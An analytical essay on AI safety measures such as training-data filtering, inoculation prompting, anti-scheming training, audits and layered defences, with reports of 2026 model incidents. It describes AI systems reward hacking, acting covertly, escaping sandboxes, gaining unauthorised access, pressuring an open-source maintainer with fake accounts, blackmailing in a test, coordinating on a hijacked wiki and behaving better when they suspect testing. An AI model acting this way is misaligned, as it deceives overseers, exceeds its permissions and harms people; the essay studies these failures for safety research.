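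O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle for an attacker would be getting the training material, since somebody who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. The collection they used and the related tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt. A second safeguard helped with this, but no combination the researchers tried withstood every attack. Their models were also small and had not been trained to follow instructions.

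Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and got models that were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise facts from a few documents, but can be toxic or obey a harmful request without knowing any. This could explain why filtering didn't keep Cicero honest. Filtering is therefore weak against deception but may be fairly strong against some kinds of misuse.

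### Inoculation prompting

Models often learn bad habits in training. One is reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the given tests and fails on everything else. Learning one bad habit can also lead a model to others. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model trained only to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

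Developers can't always find and remove every bad example in the training data. In October 2025, two groups published an easier remedy that they had found independently, which is to ask the model for the bad behaviour during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) both titled their papers *Inoculation Prompting*.

Suppose a training example has a prompt and a response that cheats. The developer adds a sentence asking for cheating to the prompt, then trains the model on the changed prompt and the same response. When people later use the model without that sentence in their prompts, it cheats much less than it would have after ordinary training.

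Tan and colleagues think this works because the request makes the response less surprising. Training raises the probability p that the model assigns to the response in each example. In the simplest case, a single choice between cheating and not cheating, each example of cheating pushes the model towards cheating in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 5% for the ordinary prompt and 90% when the prompt asks for cheating. Then 1 − p falls from 0.95 to 0.1, so the example changes the model much less.

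In one experiment, the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure-code examples. This removed almost all of the emergent misalignment, though the model still learned to write insecure code. A very similar sentence that didn't mention the bad behaviour made no difference, which supports their explanation.

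Wichers and colleagues trained a small model only on coding solutions that cheated. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Inoculation prompting needs no extra data and adds only one sentence to each example. However, it is sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Developers also have to know which bad behavior to name in the prompt, and the effect may wear off in longer training. Two of the six models in the study became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

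More seriously, Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled their training. They inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give false answers to trivia questions, then asked it about other things. When they repeated the inoculation prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written its own training examples, which is closer to how companies train their best models. In models inoculated against insecure code, even a harmless instruction such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misalignment.

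Other common remedies had the same problem. The team mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o on the result. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they asked the same questions but requested answers in a format used in programming, 25% were. A model may therefore pass a test only because the testers didn't include a cue that triggers the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues still think these remedies can be worth using, because they often remove the misalignment that appears without such cues and make the rest less frequent.

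*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether teaching a model a belief could give the same benefit as inoculation prompts. Models that learned to reward hack with these prompts scored about as well on alignment as models that never learned to do so. The researchers then trained a model on invented documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model expressed this belief consistently, even in debates and under hostile questioning. The training still did not prevent emergent misalignment, so what a model says about its principles can be a poor guide to how it will generalise.

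### Training a model to reason from rules

Scheming is when an AI secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training against it. The study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), used a method that OpenAI had already applied to its safety policies:

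1. Researchers write a short set of rules. The most important one forbids covert actions and strategic deception.
2. They show the rules to a model, give it tasks, and collect examples in which it reasons from the rules and follows them.
3. They train the model on these examples with the rules left out of the prompt, so that it has to recall them.
4. In reinforcement learning, another model that can see the rules grades its behaviour.

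Real scheming is hard to observe, so the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 situations, most of them quite unlike the training. After training, the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this and more common when they made them less aware, so the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

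Schoen and colleagues state several other limits. They still found misbehaviour when they looked harder for it. Their method relies on reasoning that people can read, and they warn that models are starting to reason in something less like ordinary English. Most importantly, they didn't study a model that already has hidden goals and behaves well in training to keep them, which is the case that people worried about scheming fear most.

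### How models behaved in 2026

Laboratory studies test one measure at a time, whereas companies release models with many at once. One of the clearest recent improvements concerns sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers let AI agents work. Anthropic gave its models tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security (2026) gives the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*:

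| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at finding security flaws and escapes its sandbox less often. So a more capable model doesn't have to be worse behaved. We can't tell from the escape rates alone which measure caused the improvement, or how the model behaves outside controlled tests.

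Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees, but he describes such judgments as "ultimately a function of vibes" because the company collects a lot of data without saying in advance what result would change its mind. He also disagrees with Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds.

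#### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AISI tested how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, giving them internet access and turning off the safeguards against such misuse. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope across ten runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. Anthropic later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

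In an October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI replayed the scenario. The model attacked just as often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when asked about such an attack separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Its training had evidently taught it to recognise the rule but not to follow it reliably. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

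Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents from about the same time, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company later raised the count to four. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was set up wrongly and was online. To look for more cases, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found none as serious.

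The testers had deliberately switched off the filters, so these incidents are not evidence that the filters fail. They show what protection remained when the models relied mainly on their own training. They also show that a false belief about being tested can be dangerous, because a model that thinks everything around it is simulated may do real damage.

#### Models that suspect a test

Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was significantly aware of evaluations and didn't always put this awareness into words. Analyses of its internal activity also indicated that the model was aware of breaking rules while it did so. Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports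 that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of trials and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaves in 3% of all trials, it misbehaves in 30% of the trials in which it suspects nothing. A model that behaves equally well whether or not it suspects a test could have the same overall rate. Researchers can try to tell the two apart by making tests more realistic or by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. But these methods are new, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes evaluations for signs of misalignment as "still nascent".

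### Easy, but how weak?

Turchin's word "easy" fits these measures once somebody has invented them. Filtering the training data adds less than 1% to the computing needed for training, an inoculation prompt is one sentence, and a company that already trains its models on human feedback can also train them on written rules. The filters took a fair amount of computing at first, but the newest version needs 3.5% as much as the older design.

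Inventing these measures was harder. Nobody could have devised inoculation prompting in 2015, because the models it works on didn't exist and nobody knew how their unwanted behaviors spread. By Turchin's definition, it became a simple solution only in 2025. But it didn't need decades of theory, and two groups found it at about the same time, so some research does produce usable measures quickly.

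Whether these measures are weak is harder to judge, because they greatly reduce the problems they target but each addresses only part of the catastrophic risk. Filters cut the share of jailbreak attempts that the model failed to refuse from 86% to under 5%, and training against scheming reduced covert actions about thirtyfold. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the risk comes from people misusing AI, that half of this involves models whose developers run good filters, and that the filters stop 90% of that half. The filters would then remove 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 9%, of the total risk.

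Anti-scheming training may be stronger than the other measures because it targets misalignment itself, and it might remove much of the risk if alignment turns out to be easy. The evidence doesn't show this yet, because the main result depends on tests that models may recognise as tests. The results so far support calling the measures "easy" more than they support calling them "weak", but they give no reason to think that any of the four is strong by itself.

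### From present models to superintelligence

All four measures work partly because people, or models that people trust, can still understand what the guarded model is doing. A classifier based on a small model can guard a larger model as long as the classifier recognises dangerous answers. A superintelligence might produce a plan whose danger neither smaller models nor people could see. Researchers would then struggle to label examples for training a better classifier.

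The results against human attackers may not carry over to a misaligned superintelligence either. In tests of the newest filters, a person needed about 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability. A misaligned superintelligence trying to get something past a filter could work much faster and might know the filter's weaknesses better than its designers. Sharma and colleagues think developers could adapt their classifiers to threats from misaligned models, but their experiments tested only attacks by people.

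Removing knowledge from the training data would probably help even less with a superintelligence. The filter worked because the models were small and had no other way to learn the missing biology. A superintelligence could look it up or work it out from the general science that the filter left in.

Inoculation prompting and training on rules have a different limitation, because developers need to know what to correct. They can name reward hacking in a prompt because they have seen it, and they can grade covert actions because a model's reasoning and records show what it did. If a more capable system developed a bad habit that they didn't recognise, they wouldn't know what to write in the inoculation prompt, and the grader might reward the habit.

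Low rates of misbehaviour are also less reassuring when a single failure could be irreversible. If a system acts covertly in 0.4% of the situations that give it an incentive to, and each situation is independent, the chance of at least one covert action in 1,000 such situations is 1 − 0.996<sup>1000</sup>, or about 98%. Most covert actions by today's models do little damage, and people can correct the model afterwards, but they might not get the chance to correct a superintelligence.

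The strongest evidence for optimism is that models' behaviour has improved while their capabilities have grown. Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files less than a tenth as often as Mythos 5. If developers can keep improving their methods at least as fast as their models, a superintelligence might have much better safeguards than any that exist today. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected it was being tested in nearly every case that AISI examined, so its developers know less about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

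## Are several weak measures together enough, or can they make things worse?

AI developers combine filters, training on rules, tests and monitoring, and hope that one will catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. A nuclear power plant, for example, has surveillance systems and emergency plans in case its normal safety measures fail. If the same approach works for AI, Turchin's dilemma is less serious than it looks, because several weak measures together could be as effective as a strong one.

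### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that five safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, meaning that one safeguard's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails, all five will miss about 0.03% of dangerous actions (0.2<sup>5</sup>), or roughly one in 3,000.

But safeguards often fail for the same reason. A flood, for instance, can disable every pump in a power plant. This is a common-cause failure, a single cause that defeats several safeguards at once. Nuclear engineers allow for such failures with the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of each layer's failures that come from a shared cause. If each of n layers fails with probability p, the chance that they all fail is approximately:

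βp + ((1 − β)p)<sup>n</sup>

If a tenth of each layer's failures share a cause, β is 0.1. The shared cause then makes all five layers fail in 2% of cases (0.1 × 0.2), and the rest of the formula adds only 0.02%. The total is about 60 times what it would be if the layers failed independently. Adding more layers hardly helps, because it doesn't reduce the 2%. Halving β would cut the total to about 1%.

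According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers of safeguards but nobody says how much a layer is worth. Yang (2026) measured this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 560 actions by AI agents that safety checks should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if they had failed independently. When an AI judge was combined with a fixed set of rules, only 1.3% of the actions got past both, which is close to the rate expected from independent failures.

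The result for the two judges corresponds to a β of about 0.46. At that value, five layers that each fail 20% of the time would all fail together about 9% of the time. Yang couldn't tell how much of the overlap came from similarities between the judges and how much from actions that were hard for anyone to judge. Nobody was trying to get past the checks, so the figures may understate how often they would fail against a determined attacker.

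Safeguards built separately can still fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recently repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents and again found substantial overlap in their failures. It also cites evidence that the errors of different AI models become more correlated as the models become more capable. If that continues, adding another AI judge will help less and less.

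### Layers that do different jobs

Turchin included multi-layer protection in his map, but he didn't think the chances of success simply add up, and he expected the approach to fail if every measure was weak. This is too pessimistic if the measures fail independently, because five with a strength of only 0.30 each would together remove 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%, of the risk. If they share most of their causes of failure, though, he is right, because five would do little more than one.

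He wanted layers that protect a system from different sides. He compared this to how a society gets people to obey the law. Parents teach a child by example and by rules, the child learns why the rules matter, and the police and neighbours keep watch. For AI, he imagined a core of fixed rules, an emulated human mind to make the main decisions, and a separate emulation to act as its conscience. The system would try out its decisions in a virtual world, and its designers would limit how far it could improve itself. Nobody knows how to emulate a human mind, so this design is itself a complex solution.

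The layers' chances of failure multiply only if the layers guard against the same danger. Suppose that half the risk comes from people misusing AI and half from misaligned AI. A filter that stops 80% of the misuse and a training method that prevents 80% of the misalignment together leave 20% of the total risk, the same as a single layer that stops 80% of both. Getting down to 4% would take two independent layers against each danger, each 80% effective.

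### Which techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether alignment techniques share failure modes. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They compared seven techniques:

- Human feedback: the standard training on people's ratings of a model's answers.
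- AI feedback: another AI rates the answers according to written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, as in the experiments of OpenAI's Superalignment team.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
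- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, developers train a new AI to do what the whole team did, and the process repeats.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own.

The next table gives the overlaps they found, leaving out cases they considered unclear.

| Condition | Techniques it may defeat |
|---|---|
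| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the extra cost | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
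| Narrow training causes emergent misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| A model generalises from its alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

The five conditions that may defeat human feedback may also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, so a company that used all three would still be exposed to all five. These three techniques are also the easiest for developers to add to their present methods. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI have fewer failure modes but would cost much more or produce less capable systems. This is close to the pattern Turchin described, in which the measures that are easy to use give the least protection.

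The failure modes overlap only partly, however. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because only dangerous generalisation may defeat both in the table, though debate is still unproven in the most capable models. In the same table, human feedback and representation engineering, both cheap, share only early pretence and dangerous generalisation as failure modes. So a developer may gain more from one cheap technique of a different kind than from several of the same kind.

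We can't calculate a β from this comparison because two techniques can share a failure mode without failing at the same time, and the entries are the authors' own judgments, which they call highly uncertain. Their text also doesn't always match their table. They write that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as vulnerable to neither. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which they consider promising additions because these work differently from the seven techniques.

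### Catching misalignment instead of preventing it

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made the case for relying on several imperfect safeguards in April 2025. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* takes its name from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman thinks researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time to know in advance whether an attempt will succeed. But he thinks they can probably detect a misaligned model and try again:

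1. Developers take a model that has finished pretraining.
2. They train it to be helpful, honest and harmless with existing methods.
3. They audit it at several points, using many methods in parallel.
4. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause.
5. They go back to an earlier stage of training and change whatever seems to have gone wrong.
6. They repeat this until the model appears aligned. If it keeps failing in the same way, they change plans.
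7. After release they keep monitoring the model, and return to step 4 if they see a serious warning sign.

Bowman doesn't think any single audit is reliable enough, but he expects about six largely independent ones, each done to a high standard, to be sufficient for early AGI that is roughly as capable as human experts.

How much protection this gives depends on how often training produces a misaligned model. Call that chance m, and let f be the chance that a misaligned model passes every audit. If aligned models always pass and developers keep trying until a model does, the chance that the model they accept is misaligned is:

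mf / (mf + 1 − m)

The table assumes five layers that each fail 20% of the time. The chance that all five fail at once, f, is 0.03% if they fail independently and 2% if a tenth of their failures share a cause.

| Chance that an attempt produces a misaligned model | Accepted model is misaligned: independent audits | Accepted model is misaligned: a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% | 2% |
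| 90% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 99% | 3% | 67% |

Audits that are reassuring when alignment is moderately hard can be nearly useless when it is very hard, because then almost all the models that pass are misaligned. Bowman aims his plan mainly at cases of intermediate difficulty, where trial and error can work. In harder cases, he thinks repeated failures could at least provide evidence of the danger.

The calculation also assumes that the audits work as well in the hundredth round as in the first. Bowman warns that they may not, because each round favours models whose problems the audits happen to miss. He thinks a full set of excellent audits might hold up for thousands of rounds, but an unlucky developer with only two or three audits could fail after a handful of rounds. It therefore matters whether developers correct the cause of a problem or only train away the sign that revealed it.

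In one case Bowman described online, testers found a serious fault that had persisted in a Claude model through substantial safety training. A colleague then noticed that the company had forgotten to include some training data prepared for the purpose. Bowman wrote that the fault was due at least in part to a typing error in a configuration file. The audits helped uncover a mistake that could be corrected without new theory.

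*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a January 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, tested Anthropic's audits on models trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that hides its intentions would be harder to catch. Awareness of being tested could also be a common cause of failure, because it can make every behavioural test less informative. Audits of a model's internal activity might still work, which is a good reason to include them.

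Combining the layers is also harder than using any one of them. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses Anthropic's first report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine ways the model might cause a catastrophe.

Google DeepMind's plan from the same month reflects a similar choice. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that some approaches could offer more robust guarantees but may not be ready in time, while others are rougher but available sooner. Because they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, they prefer "anytime" measures, which developers can quickly add to their current methods when needed. They also support slower research, including agent foundations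 and formal methods, as a separate investment.

Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model. In case that fails, they also monitor the model and restrict what it can reach, as a company would with an employee it doesn't trust. The two lines do different jobs, as Turchin recommended, but they can still fail for the same reason. Shah and colleagues note that an AI used as a monitor might itself be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees. They also advise caution about training a model against its own monitor, since the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. For safeguards against misuse, they recommend that one group build them and a separate group attack them in tests, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

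DeepMind's plan assumes that capabilities won't jump suddenly, which would let developers test their methods as models improve, and it leaves new risks from superintelligence to later work. Bowman expects the assumptions behind his plan to start failing once AI is far better than people at reasoning. So the strongest advocates of combining weak measures claim that the combination could be enough for AI up to a certain level of capability, after which people would need something stronger.

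### The climber who is certain to fall

Some philosophers think safety measures can be worse than useless. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. A fall now might break some bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her, so giving her the chalk would be wrong.

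Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. Certain failure: AI safety will fail at some point. They define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: with safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than without them.
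4. Common decency: we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.
5. Therefore, we shouldn't provide the safety measures.

They don't extend this to ordinary safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't help the instruments become more dangerous.

#### Is failure certain?

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to expect safety measures to fail. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety also needs very precise control, which causing harm doesn't. And even if AI became equally good at protecting people and harming them, the balance would fluctuate, and the first bad fluctuation would be worse the later it came.

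These are good reasons to think that safety will never be perfect, but imperfect safety doesn't make failure certain. If the risk is the same every year, failure becomes almost certain in the long run. But if the risk is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of ever failing stays below 20%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think safety is unlikely to improve that quickly, but somebody could reasonably reject that forecast. Their later article *AI Survival Stories* examines four ways in which humanity might survive, including two in which something stops AI from becoming more powerful.

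#### Is a later failure worse?

A later failure need not be worse if people use the time to prepare for it. The paper accepts that some measures both prevent a fall and soften it. Handles fixed to the rock would let the climber go higher, but she could also grab them on the way down, so they might be worthwhile overall. Emergency plans and better-protected infrastructure could serve the same purpose for AI. The paper replies that preparation depends on the same fallible people and that nobody can undo a death.

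There may also be a limit to how much damage an AI failure can do. If AI could already kill everyone, delaying the failure wouldn't increase the damage much. The authors suggest that a more powerful AI could do something worse than kill people, such as torture them forever. But they concede that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it.

#### Do safety measures let AI climb higher?

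The comparison premise fits a measure that delays failure while companies keep making AI more powerful, but not a ban or a pause, which would keep the climber near the ground. In the forum discussion *ai safety a climb to armageddon*, one reader objected that halting development is the main measure that people such as Yudkowsky argue for. The paper doesn't necessarily conflict with this objection, since it mentions bans on some AI research and hardware restrictions as possible consequences of its argument. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer some simple solutions to others, not to reject them all.

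#### What happens after the first failure?

The argument that weak measures can make things worse looks only at the first failure, but what matters is the total harm. The paper gives the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, when we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but is obviously still right. The paper responds that AI is different because we can't be sure the later disasters will happen, and a small one might lead people to prevent them.

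Much therefore depends on how people would react to a small disaster. Imagine that AI passes through three levels of power. A failure at either of the lower two levels kills thousands of people, and a failure at the highest kills everyone. These percentages are invented:

| Safety measure | Chance of failure at each level | Chance that everyone dies if an earlier failure stops AI development | Chance that everyone dies if development always continues |
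|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 50%, 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Moderate at every level | 20%, 20%, 20% | 12.8% | 20% |
| Moderate, but useless at the highest level | 20%, 20%, 50% | 32% | 50% |
| Strong at every level | 5%, 5%, 5% | 4.5% | 5% |

If an early failure would stop development, the moderate measure doesn't reduce the chance of extinction, because it mostly prevents the smaller disasters that would have made people stop. In that case, a measure that works only on weaker AI more than doubles the chance of extinction. This is a concern because several of today's safeguards may not carry over to superintelligence. If development would continue after a small disaster, none of the measures makes extinction more likely.

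### Hidden warning signs

A disaster might persuade people to slow down, but so might an AI that lies, breaks its rules or escapes from a test, even if it harms nobody. Safety work that makes such behaviour rarer could therefore make people less careful.

This argument came up in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, a debate between two LessWrong users, Herd and cousin_it (2026). Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), an AI-written account of the debate, summarises the worry that some alignment work may do more harm than good by hiding evidence of misalignment, leading to fewer warnings, less fear and less caution. One reply in the debate was that refusing to do the work until the warnings have come, and then doing it at the last minute, would be like playing chicken with the headlights off.

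Events in 2026 give some support to the idea that visible misbehaviour makes people more cautious. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes three major incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments and took unauthorised actions, and links them to researchers' calls for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training after such incidents. But the pauses were temporary, and both companies went on to develop more capable models, so warnings have so far slowed development only a little. Nobody died in these incidents, so they are weak evidence of how governments would react to a disaster that killed thousands.

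Warnings can also stay hidden for reasons unrelated to alignment research. In one of the incidents, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work together. According to Moody, the company seems to have known about this many months before the public did. Requiring companies to report incidents might preserve more warnings than having researchers deliberately leave faults in place.

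Only some types of safety work risk hiding warnings. Training a model not to show a particular fault can remove the evidence and leave the cause, as happened with the inoculated models that passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training. Audits and interpretability are meant to uncover evidence, and researchers can also produce warnings deliberately. In one exercise, Anthropic put Claude in an invented situation where it resorted to blackmail. A member of the company's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", including policymakers.

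Waiting for a warning would be especially risky for long research whose steps must be done one after another. If a solution takes five years and the warning comes two years before dangerous AI, even an unlimited budget may not produce it in time. The warning-sign argument is therefore stronger against quick fixes for visible faults, which developers could apply later, than against slow research into the causes of those faults.

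### Safety methods that speed up the race

Some safety methods also make AI more useful. A model fresh from pretraining often ignores instructions and behaves erratically, and training on human feedback corrects much of this. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Later that year, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained similarly, and its success drew much more money into AI.

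Cappelen and colleagues warn that if AI seems safe, it attracts more funding, which brings dangerous AI sooner. Filters can have a similar effect, since they let Anthropic sell Fable to everyone, and every new customer helps pay for the next model.

The reply is that usefulness also makes a method spread. Dung and Mai don't count cost as a failure mode of training on human feedback, because companies have commercial reasons to use it anyway. A safer method that made products worse might never be used. It is also unclear how much training on human feedback sped up the race, since competitors might have found another way to make models follow instructions. A commenter on the climber paper thought companies were rushing ahead even without any promising alignment method.

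In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues that every solution will have leaks that a superintelligence could exploit. He argues that work on safer AI therefore encourages reckless development, because people assume somebody will find an answer in time. Yampolskiy told him that such work might raise the chance of controlling AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

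They disagree about how much safety work achieves, but whether that work does harm also depends on how much sooner it brings dangerous AI. In the base case used earlier, where the research takes an average of ten years and dangerous AI arrives in an average of three, the complex solution alone reduces the risk by an expected 22%. To illustrate the trade-off, we can add a simple measure that has a 95% chance of being in place and helps whenever the complex solution is late, but also shortens the wait for dangerous AI.

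| Strength of the simple measure | How much sooner AI must arrive for the measure to do net harm |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | No speed-up is enough |
| 0.05 | About eight months |
| 0.01 | About seven weeks |

A measure with a strength of 0.30 is worth having even if dangerous AI arrives at once, because its own expected value of 28.5% is greater than the 22% it puts at risk. A very weak measure does harm if it speeds up the race even slightly. Training on human feedback could be in either group, depending on how hard alignment is. Protecting model weights is less likely to speed up the race, because it costs money, does little to make a product more attractive, and makes it harder for rivals to catch up by theft.

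## Could AI do the slow research in time?

In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of the research on how to align AI. This could produce a complex solution in time, because a developer with one capable AI researcher can run thousands of copies. OpenAI's Superalignment team based its plans on this idea in 2023, when no model was good enough to try it. By 2026, Anthropic's models were doing some alignment research, and people had begun to measure how well they did it.

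### Faster than what?

In the base case, the research takes an average of ten years (r) and dangerous AI arrives in an average of three (d), so the chance that the research comes first is d/(r + d), or 23%. If AI made the research three times as fast, r would fall to 3.3 years and the chance would rise to 47%. Making the research about 1.4 times as fast would be enough to make the complex solution as valuable as the simple measure with a strength of 0.30.

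However, an AI that can do alignment research can probably also help make AI more capable. If both kinds of work go three times as fast, d falls to one year and the chance is 23% again. The chance depends only on the ratio of r to d, so it rises only if alignment research speeds up more than capability work does.

An equal speed-up can make things worse if part of the research takes a fixed amount of serial time. Suppose the research can't succeed in its first two years and AI can't shorten them, perhaps because people have to wait to see how real systems behave. The last column of the table shows the effect.

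| Alignment research | Capability work | Chance that research is first | With a fixed two-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | Present speed | 23% | 12% |
| 3 times as fast | Present speed | 47% | 24% |
| 3 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 23% | 3% |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 17% | 2% |
| 10 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 50% | 7% |

With the fixed two-year minimum, speeding up everything else threefold cuts the chance of finishing the research in time from 12% to 3%, because dangerous AI will usually arrive before the two years are over.

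### How much has AI sped up research?

The most detailed evidence on capability work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They relied partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

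That figure depends on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

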